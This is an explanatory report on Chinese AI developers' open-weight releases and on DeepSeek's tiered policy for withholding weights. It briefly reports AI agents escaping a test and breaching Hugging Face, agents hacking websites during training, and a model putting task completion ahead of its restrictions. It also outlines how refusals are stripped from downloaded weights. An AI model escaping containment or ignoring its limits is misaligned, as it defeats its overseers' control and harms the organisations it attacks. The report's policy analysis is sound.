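# Chinese AI developers on safety, open weights and human oversight

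## Who are the Chinese developers, and what does releasing weights involve?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a program structure and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish weights for anyone to download, a practice called open weights, which has led to wide use of their models. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count for August 2026 that found seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight.

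The same Chinese companies say that AI must be safe, benefit people widely and stay under human control. Releasing weights openly helps spread the benefits but complicates safety and human control, because a developer cannot take back weights that others have copied. This mattered less when the models were weak. By late 2026, some were close to the frontier, the highest capability of any general-purpose model at the time. In early December, DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, published conditions under which it would withhold weights.

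### The developers

Eight companies build most of the Chinese models that compete internationally. The table gives each company's position in the first week of December 2026, or at an earlier date if its latest known release is older.

| Developer | Owner or origin | Flagship model | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up founded in 2023; its parent is the hedge fund High-Flyer | V4.1-Flash (September, updated 17 October) | Yes |
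| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group in Hangzhou | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | No; a smaller Qwen4 model is public |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University | GLM-5.4 (23 November) | Not yet; promised without a date |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro (late October) | Yes, since early November |
| MiniMax | Shanghai company founded in 2021, on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | M4 (3 December) | Not yet; hoped for within weeks |
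| Tencent | Games and messaging group, owner of WeChat | Hy4 (4 November) | Yes, since 20 November |
| ByteDance | Internet group behind Douyin and TikTok | Doubao (Seed) series | Main models closed in 2025; smaller ones public |
| Xiaomi | Maker of phones, appliances and cars | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | Yes |

Several of these companies now sell access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October and posted the weights twelve days later on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Tencent waited sixteen days with Hy4. In early December, Z.ai and MiniMax were selling models whose weights they had not yet published. Z.ai says it will publish GLM-5.4 once it has finished hardening the model for safety, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco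 regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the company has set no date. MiniMax hopes to publish M4 within a few weeks, after internal and third-party safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The number of open flagship models on any given day therefore depends a good deal on whether one includes those whose weights have been promised but not yet published.

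Alibaba has made no such promise for Qwen4-Max. It did open a smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model of a new family, yet it outperformed the older and larger V4-Pro in tests by several parties. The company therefore began phasing out V4-Pro in September, and V4.1-Pro is still to come. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi had introduced MiMo-V2.6 as an open family.

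### What a download gives the user

The first step in using a released model is to copy its files, which can be very large. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is fully downloadable, has 2.8 trillion parameters. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* calculates that these take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it sends each fragment of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. This saves computation but little storage, because the next fragment may need different sub-networks.

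Anyone can download the weights, but not everyone has the hardware to run a large model. In the Chinese version of its V4.1-Flash announcement, DeepSeek (2026) invites organisations that want to deploy the model at large scale to get in touch if they have about 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster. Smaller models need much less hardware. Qwen4-35B-A3B, as its name indicates, has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At half a byte per parameter, the whole model takes up less than 20 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card.

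Once the hardware is in place, running the model takes a few commands. According to the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the user installs vLLM, a free program for serving models, starts a server with it, and sends requests to an address on their own machine. The prompts and answers can then stay on that machine, which is a large part of the appeal for companies with confidential data or code. For example, Xataka reports that the financial firm Revolut had 2,000 engineers program with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.3 on the company's own servers.

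Users can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, and it can turn a general model into a legal assistant or improve its Japanese. Some national AI projects depend on it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which had government funding and launched in March as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

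The same access lets a user remove refusals without the developer's consent. A chat model declines dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, usually late in the process, and that behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned. A user can remove it by training the model on examples in which it complies. A user can also remove it without training, by comparing the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finding the pattern that separates the two, and editing the weights to suppress that pattern. Adding expertise that the model never acquired is harder, and both Moonshot and Tencent say they kept offensive hacking material out of the training data for their current flagship models.

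Finally, the user can pass the model on, altered or not, on terms set by the licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence for V4.1-Flash, which permits nearly anything, including commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Tencent chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. Moonshot wrote its own licence with two commercial conditions. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. According to Xataka, Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 and required a safety review from providers with revenue above $10 billion. These are legal obligations that nothing in the files enforces, so they may well restrain a large cloud company but will hardly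 restrain a criminal.

### What the developer gives up

The alternative is API access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and outside software sends it requests through an account. The developer can use filters to block requests before they reach the model and to check answers before they are returned. It can also log the exchanges and search the logs for signs of abuse. Whoever runs the model controls these guardrails, and downloaded weights do not include them.

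Once the weights are public, the original developer can no longer filter what other people ask their own copies to do, and has no logs that might show someone preparing an attack. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and a user who wants to keep the flaw will not. The developer also cannot in practice recall the model, because taking down the download page leaves every existing copy intact. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* makes the milder claim that developers have less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than they would with a hosted service.

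A developer that hosts a model can replace it for all its API customers at once. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would send every API request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash instead. A developer cannot make such a change to a copy running on someone else's machine.

The contrast is less sharp in practice for two reasons. First, the biggest models need a data centre, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can add its own guardrails but does not have to. Second, the harm a model does depends partly on the system around it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the permissions a user grants to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) and the isolated environment it works in. Still, a developer deciding whether to release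 a model's weights cannot count on the host or the surrounding system to make it safe. DeepSeek's new policy therefore has the company test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### Open weights and open source

Chinese companies and newspapers usually call this "open source", as do many Western ones. The term comes from software, where it means that the human-readable code is public under a licence that lets others change it. A competent programmer can inspect the program line by line and, with the build instructions, rebuild it from scratch. Open weights offer less. Hall notes that developers of such models do not usually release the training data or code, so users can modify the finished model but cannot reproduce it or see what went into it.

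Some Chinese developers publish much more than the weights. DeepSeek and MiniMax issue technical reports on their architectures, and Tencent released a system card, a document of safety test results, with Hy4. The missing training data still matters for safety. ITHome's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* relays Tencent's statement that Hy4 learned only defensive security material. Outsiders cannot check this against the training set, so they have to infer whether it is true from how the model performs.

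### How open release became normal, and how far behind it runs

Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights since 2023, but several other Chinese companies at first kept their best models closed. That changed after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, with public weights and a paper on the method. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, and within about a week DeepSeek's app led Apple's American download chart. By that summer Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had all published the weights of their flagship models. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5. The commercial reasons seem fairly clear, since free weights attract attention abroad that a little-known Chinese company could not easily buy, and the company can still charge for running the model.

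The important measure for safety is how long a new ability is available only through an API before a downloadable model has it too. Analysts estimate this lag by taking a level that open models have reached and counting back to when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, looked only at cyber tasks and found that two Chinese models trailed by four to seven months. Both estimates predate this autumn's American and Chinese flagship models. A lag counted from public releases also leaves out anything a company keeps for its own use.

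Newer scores suggest that the gap varies a lot by task. In a comparison table reproduced by ITHome, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, it scores 74.7 against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, partly because of the data Moonshot chose to remove. Measures from outside the company are less favorable than the Terminal-Bench result. Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, places the model first among open-weight systems and thirteenth overall. MiniMax concedes that M4 is well behind the best models outside China, and the evaluation firm Vals AI ranked it fifteenth of 45, as ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) reports. "About four months" is probably best understood as an average over tasks on which the Chinese models are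 nearly level and tasks on which they are far behind.

### The state bodies, and what "control" means

Four Chinese institutions have a say in what the developers may release:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and generative AI. Developers need its permission to offer their models to the public in China, where ABC Color counts 1,245 registered services at the end of October.
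- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts the technical standards that turn general rules into specific tests and procedures.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, steers industrial policy and is broadly on the side of growth.
- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, including those on technology. Open weights have so far gone abroad without an export licence, as Homeland Security News Wire notes.

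Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, written after visits to DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and others, concludes that the major labs side with the NDRC but depend on the CAC for their permits. The author also heard in one late-night conversation that the CAC was taking a relatively hands-off approach for the time being, but this is thin evidence and dates from the spring.

Companies and officials both speak of keeping AI under human control. Human oversight means that people can understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does. Open weights change who can do this. The developer of a hosted model can shut it off for everyone, but when a model is downloaded, each operator oversees only their own copy and nobody oversees them all.

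Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. Engineers already see small, correctable versions of the problem. One Chinese developer told Lingua Sinica that the main challenge in training the company's agents was stopping them from hacking websites.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less human work in each round. This matters for oversight because people who no longer do the research may lose the understanding needed to correct its results. In its launch post for M4, the Chinese developer MiniMax lists "RSI" among the tasks on which it rates the model, alongside domain knowledge and chip design.

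## How do the developers reconcile open weights with safety and human welfare?

In its risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek argues that publishing weights speeds up research and economic innovation and lets outsiders check how a model behaves, according to the technology journalist 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company also argues that organisations that run a model themselves can keep their data under local control and build defences suited to their own needs. It says these defences complement closed systems and make everyone less dependent on a single point of failure.

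On this view, openness can itself improve safety, but DeepSeek does not claim it always does, since the same policy describes models whose weights the company would withhold.

Two years earlier, in December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed a more general set of AI Safety Commitments, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). They promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. A company can keep all of these promises whether or not it publishes weights, so they do not settle how to reconcile open weights with safety.

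### Welfare as wide access

When Chinese developers speak of welfare, they mostly mean human well-being and wide access to the technology. Their usual slogan is "AI for good and for all". "For all" translates *puhui*, a word for benefits that reach ordinary people at a price they can afford, which also appears in the Chinese term for inclusive finance. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the word in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Explaining a price cut, he said that everyone should be able to afford to use AI. The four systemic risks in DeepSeek's policy all concern harm to people, and 程's account of the policy does not mention the welfare of AI systems.

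Open weights probably spread the benefits, but most of the evidence is indirect. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European think-tank report from 2025, notes that few studies measure the economic effect of open-weight models. It draws on evidence from open-source software, which, by one study's estimate, will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. The national models that Singapore and Japan have built on Qwen and DeepSeek are more direct evidence, since neither project had to pay to train a model from scratch.

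Cheap access also helps people who want to do harm. The developers' other arguments have to be weighed with that in mind.

### Inspection by outsiders

Li Xiaojian, who runs the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Global Times that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones. Researchers can send prompts to a hosted model and read its answers for as long as the provider allows. With the weights, they can also keep an exact version, test it without asking permission, record its internal activity, and fine-tune it to see how it behaves when it no longer refuses requests. When he spoke, Li's company had just published its own assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1, which described cases where the model put finishing a task ahead of following its restrictions.

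This is a good argument that openness helps research, but a weaker one that it prevents harm, because outsiders usually receive the weights when everyone else does. By the time they find a flaw, it is already in copies that the developer cannot correct. Commissioned reviews can also come too late. DeepSeek asked Concordia AI (安远AI), an independent Chinese safety organisation, to assess a version of V4-Pro, and the results came out on 25 November, more than two months after DeepSeek had begun phasing the model out.

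Because the developers publish so little, outsiders have also had to inspect the models themselves. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, about 31 models. The total presumably includes many small variants that hardly need a full report, so the share may well be higher for flagship models. DeepSeek now promises a model card with every general-purpose release, summarizing test results and explaining why it decided to release the model.

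### Defenders: the Hugging Face intrusion

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defence. Their best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an American model library, by an autonomous system of AI agents. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They later turned out to be OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test.

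Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what intruders had done. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but they had to submit real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems.

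The case supports two of DeepSeek's arguments, local control of data and independence from a single supplier. It offers less support for the claim that defenders benefit from adapting models, since Hugging Face does not mention modifying GLM-5.2. Hugging Face benefited from having a capable local model that would answer its requests. It advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident, and says its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

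Developers can also help defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to a "trusted access" programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that American developers should move from refusing everyone alike towards this kind of controlled access. But a company may lose time if it has not enrolled before an attack, and even after enrolling it must send its data to the supplier.

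### Attackers: the Vapor Panda campaign

In late October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of the organisations (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026).

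The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. It ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. The techniques were familiar, and the agents mainly added speed and scale.

This case is less clear evidence about open weights than Hugging Face's, because CrowdStrike's published findings do not establish whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of a DeepSeek model or paid for DeepSeek's API. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says that the group may have cut its costs by running models on its own systems. If so, DeepSeek had no means of stopping it. If the group used the API, DeepSeek could have filtered the requests and closed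 the account, and the failure was in DeepSeek's guardrails.

Reports on why hackers choose DeepSeek fit either explanation. In an alert of 13 November, the FBI said Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-run copies of ARTEX that investigators had analysed, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when a user describes an attack as a security test. Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 gives much the same reasons in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. His firm had seen no attacks with the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

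A hosted DeepSeek model can cost very little to use. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash with a minimum price of $0.003 per million tokens, which applies at off-peak hours to text that its servers have recently processed. At that rate, the reading would cost about $4. The real bill would be higher, because some of the text is always new and the model's output costs extra. Liang described this same affordability as a public good.

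Attackers could still have used AI if developers had kept their weights private. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. TeamT5 found one group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and Amazon's security researchers saw ARTEX agents stealing the keys to other people's AI accounts. Hosted models are harder to abuse, but determined groups still get some use out of them.

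Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that safety rules that restrict legitimate security work put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers still have capable models. This is a strong reason to give defenders better tools but a weaker reason to publish weights, because open releases are one of the ways attackers get capable models.

Defenders also differ widely in what they can do with a downloaded model. Hugging Face has the engineers and processors to use one, but many smaller organizations may not. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Kaspersky found a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, in which attackers went from installing an AI-directed implant to controlling administrator accounts in three to four days. Kaspersky does not link the attack to any particular model. A school without a security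 team is unlikely to benefit much from being allowed to run GLM-5.2.

### Local data and dependence on a supplier

The argument that open weights let users keep their data local is the easiest to accept, because a hospital or bank can run the model itself and does not have to trust a foreign company with its records. But an attacker who runs the model locally gets the same privacy.

Open weights also protect users from a supplier that raises prices, withdraws a model or refuses a request, but only for models that are already public. Alibaba has not published Qwen4-Max, so companies that built on earlier Qwen models can keep using those but cannot download the new flagship. Wide reuse also means that a flaw in a popular Qwen model could persist in many models derived from it, which Alibaba cannot correct itself. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to longform.social's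 summary of a paper called *Two Loops*.

### Releases that cannot be undone

CFG's main objection is that open weights come with "no undo button". ARTEX illustrates the problem, although it is ordinary software and not a model. Its developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. In early November, researchers could still find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

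Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and CFG says they sometimes do so by accident. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, and standard tests often miss the change. Outside tests have found that several Chinese models have fairly weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them.

The developers have two main replies. The first is to build in protections that still work after release, which DeepSeek's policy favours. Other companies have removed offensive hacking material from their training data. Li of Fangcun AI told the journalists Ding and Anderson that this is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can eliminate the risk. DeepSeek's licence and terms of use also cover the harms in its policy, but they restrain only users who respect them.

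The other reply is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do. If an equally capable model is already available to download, publishing another one changes little. DeepSeek's assessments record a model's marginal contribution to each risk, and the company allows release most readily when a stronger open model already exists.

Measuring a model's marginal risk against other companies' models is probably the most important part of the reconciliation, but it has an obvious weakness. If every company does this, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. DeepSeek's assessments also record the cumulative contribution, which suggests that the company sees the problem. But as CFG points out, if one company publishes a model that another would consider too dangerous, the second company's marginal risk then looks smaller.

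The argument is also weakest for the leading developer, because no comparable open model exists yet. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". A developer who believes this cannot defend the next release only by pointing out that earlier ones did little damage.

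### Commercial and strategic motives

Most of these companies had strong reasons unrelated to safety for publishing their weights. Those reasons help predict what a company will do when safety and business conflict, though they do not make the safety arguments wrong.

For DeepSeek, the best evidence concerns recruitment and reputation. In the 36Kr interview, Liang said that closed models give only a temporary lead, that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that open source is more a matter of culture than of business. Founders tend to describe their own motives favourably, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and publishes V4.1-Flash under a licence with no revenue conditions. These facts fit his account better than they fit an attempt to earn money from every copy.

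Moonshot's reasons for opening its weights look more commercial. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told Tencent News in early 2024 that a company with a leading model probably had no good reason to open it, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. Moonshot published the weights of its flagship model in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. The timing suggests that the company changed its mind because of competition. The commercial conditions in its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that it hopes to make money from wide use.

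Alibaba sells cloud computing, and free models bring developers to its platform. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era, referring to the free operating system that helped Google dominate mobile services. CFG describes the general strategy as giving away one product to increase demand for others. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed while publishing a smaller related model fits this strategy well, though concern about cyber misuse could also explain it.

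CNA reported in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had climbed quickly in usage rankings, that the company had just raised about $4 billion in a share sale, and that its stock had risen nearly nine-fold since January. Openness may have contributed, but the share price rose for many reasons, and these figures cannot isolate the effect of openness. The evidence is too thin to assign a particular motive to MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance or Xiaomi, beyond the wish for foreign users that most of the industry shares. According to Lingua Sinica, an unnamed industry source told The Beijing News that they hoped companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt Chinese models.

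Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, identify several strategies for turning adoption into revenue but consider their long-term viability uncertain.

American chip controls may be another motive for releasing open weights. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A company with too few chips to serve customers around the world can let them run its models on their own hardware. This explanation is plausible for the whole industry, but the evidence is circumstantial. *Two Loops* makes the related argument that efficient open models let Chinese industry as a whole collect valuable data while relying less on the most advanced chips.

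The Chinese state has its own interest in openness, which Xi Jinping has publicly supported. CNA says Beijing uses open source to present itself as an alternative to the United States, while state media accuse Washington of building an "AI Iron Curtain". Meinhardt and Nong conclude that government support has contributed substantially to the success of open models but is not the only cause.

American critics see the same spread of Chinese models as a danger. *Red Lines* (2026), a US policy paper, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and emphasises that developers release it with open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models that customers can run themselves, which gives both companies a business reason to stress the risks of open weights.

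## When would the developers withhold weights?

DeepSeek has given the fullest answer of any Chinese developer. On 3 December 2026, it posted a twelve-page summary of its systemic-risk policy in the transparency section of its website. Under the policy, DeepSeek will not release a model if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. The rule for open weights is stricter. If a model matches the world's best in a dangerous field, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it has documented a safety margin between the remaining risk and a red line, the level that risk must not reach.

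Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek has not withheld the weights of any particular model under these rules. The company writes that it rarely has to decide whether to release a model, and more often has to decide through which channel and on what conditions. It assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, so approval to sell access to a model does not include permission to publish its weights.

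### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek evaluates its models in four risk areas, which 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains roughly as follows:

- Cyberattacks, where a model lowers the skill that an attacker needs.
- Chemical and biological risks, where a model helps someone design or develop a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model changes people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception.
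- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

According to The Beijing News, DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is therefore one of the abilities that could lead DeepSeek to keep weights private.

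In each area, DeepSeek asks three questions in order:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the mitigations available in the release channel reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level?

DeepSeek distinguishes a model that deceives people from one that could deceive them but shows no inclination to. When weights are open, a lack of harmful tendencies is more reassuring about some risks than others. If a model knows how to help build a weapon but usually refuses, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Few users have a reason to make a model harder to shut down, so its tendencies at release probably matter more for loss of control than for misuse.

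When DeepSeek releases open weights, it has to rely mainly on what the model learned in training. 程 reports that the company checks the sources of its training data, filters the text, and later uses labelled examples to teach the model safe behaviour. After a release, it follows public reports and research about the model and accepts feedback.

DeepSeek also tests candidates for open release with the service-level safeguards switched off. This comes close to how a downloaded model behaves when run unchanged, but a hostile user would alter the model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic altered a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. The refusals weakened, but the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Switching off service-level safeguards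 does not remove refusals learned in training, so DeepSeek would get a better idea of the worst case if it also tested an altered copy.

Finally, DeepSeek combines the test results with an account of how the harm might happen. For each harm, it records the likelihood and severity, the uncertainty and its sources, and how much the release would add to existing risks.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each candidate with two groups of existing models. The open-weight reference set contains the strongest models that anyone can download. The frontier reference set contains the world's leading models that users can reach only through a controlled service. Based on this comparison, DeepSeek places the candidate in one of three tiers for each risk area.

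| Tier | The model's position in that risk area | Requirements before DeepSeek can release the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model in the open-weight reference set | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest model in the open-weight reference set, but below the frontier reference set | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply strict mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; test without guardrails and consider a staged release; get explicit approval from the ethics committee |
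| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | Carry out a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, document the margin internally, and get the committee's approval; otherwise the weights stay private |

A red-line analysis examines how close the remaining risk comes to the level DeepSeek has ruled out. At L2, DeepSeek can expect to release the weights once it has met the conditions. At L3, it assumes it will withhold them unless the analysis shows why it should release them.

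Because DeepSeek sets the tiers separately for each area, a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still reach L3 in cyberattacks. The company cannot release a model's weights for one area and withhold them for another, so the strictest tier the model reaches in any area presumably determines what happens to all of its weights.

Press accounts differ slightly on two points. 程 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* list testing without guardrails as a condition for L2, while 刘 and TechNode say it applies to every candidate for open release. This is most likely a general rule that DeepSeek repeats for L2. 程 also says an L1 model has lower *risk* than the strongest open model, while IT之家 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* say it has lower *capability*. The second difference matters more, because a less capable model can be riskier if it is more willing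 to help with something harmful.

A model that fails an assessment may still be released later. DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing a capability could move a model into a lower tier. For example, if a model reached L3 only in cyberattacks, DeepSeek could train a version with less offensive hacking skill and assess it again. The rule may therefore weaken or delay open models more often than it keeps models permanently closed.

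### A worked example: V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, a version of V4-Pro. That version predates the policy, so the following only illustrates how the tiers might apply.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It finds that the model's dangerous capabilities are below those of the best open-weight model in each of the five areas tested. These five areas correspond to DeepSeek's four because Concordia AI counts chemical and biological risks separately.

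On capability alone, V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in every area. DeepSeek could then publish the weights once the model had passed the ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

If DeepSeek ranks models by risk, the result is less certain. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, and it found V4 Pro 0813 clearly more likely than the other models to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. DeepSeek might then have to put the model in L2 for harmful manipulation, in which case releasing the weights would require the committee's approval even if the model stayed in L1 for every other risk.

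The date of the comparison could also change the tier. V4 Pro 0813's version number suggests that it dates from 13 August. Four days later, ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. DeepSeek could not have counted GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model that week, although Concordia AI could by November. V4 Pro 0813 may also have been below the best open-weight model in August, but the November comparison does not show this.

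### How a rival's release raises the L1 ceiling

The strongest model people can already download sets the upper limit of L1, so the limit rises whenever another company publishes a stronger one.

Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's models show how this could work. On an Anthropic benchmark for exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's flow of execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while the earlier GLM-5.2 never did. Suppose GLM-5.2 were the strongest open model and DeepSeek used only this benchmark. A new DeepSeek model that succeeded in 2% of the tasks would be L2 for cyberattacks, so the company would need a red-line analysis, strict mitigations and the committee's approval.

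If Z.ai then published GLM-5.3, the same DeepSeek model would fall below the strongest open model and drop to L1. The model could do as much damage as before, but DeepSeek would have fewer steps to complete before releasing it.

The marginal-risk argument supports this, since withholding the weaker model would protect few people once GLM-5.3 was available. But TeamT5's observations about DeepSeek and the costlier Kimi K3 suggest that attackers do not always use the strongest model. A weaker model that is much cheaper to run could therefore add a good deal of risk that a ranking by capability alone would miss.

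The ceiling is also unlikely to drop, because published weights stay in circulation. DeepSeek's own releases can raise it too, because an L2 model may become the strongest open model once its weights are public. Later models that fall just short of it would then count as L1.

The policy requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so DeepSeek can keep releasing models that stay just behind the leader as L1 without one, even as the risk adds up. The policy should catch some of these cases because DeepSeek also records the cumulative contribution of each release and can stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

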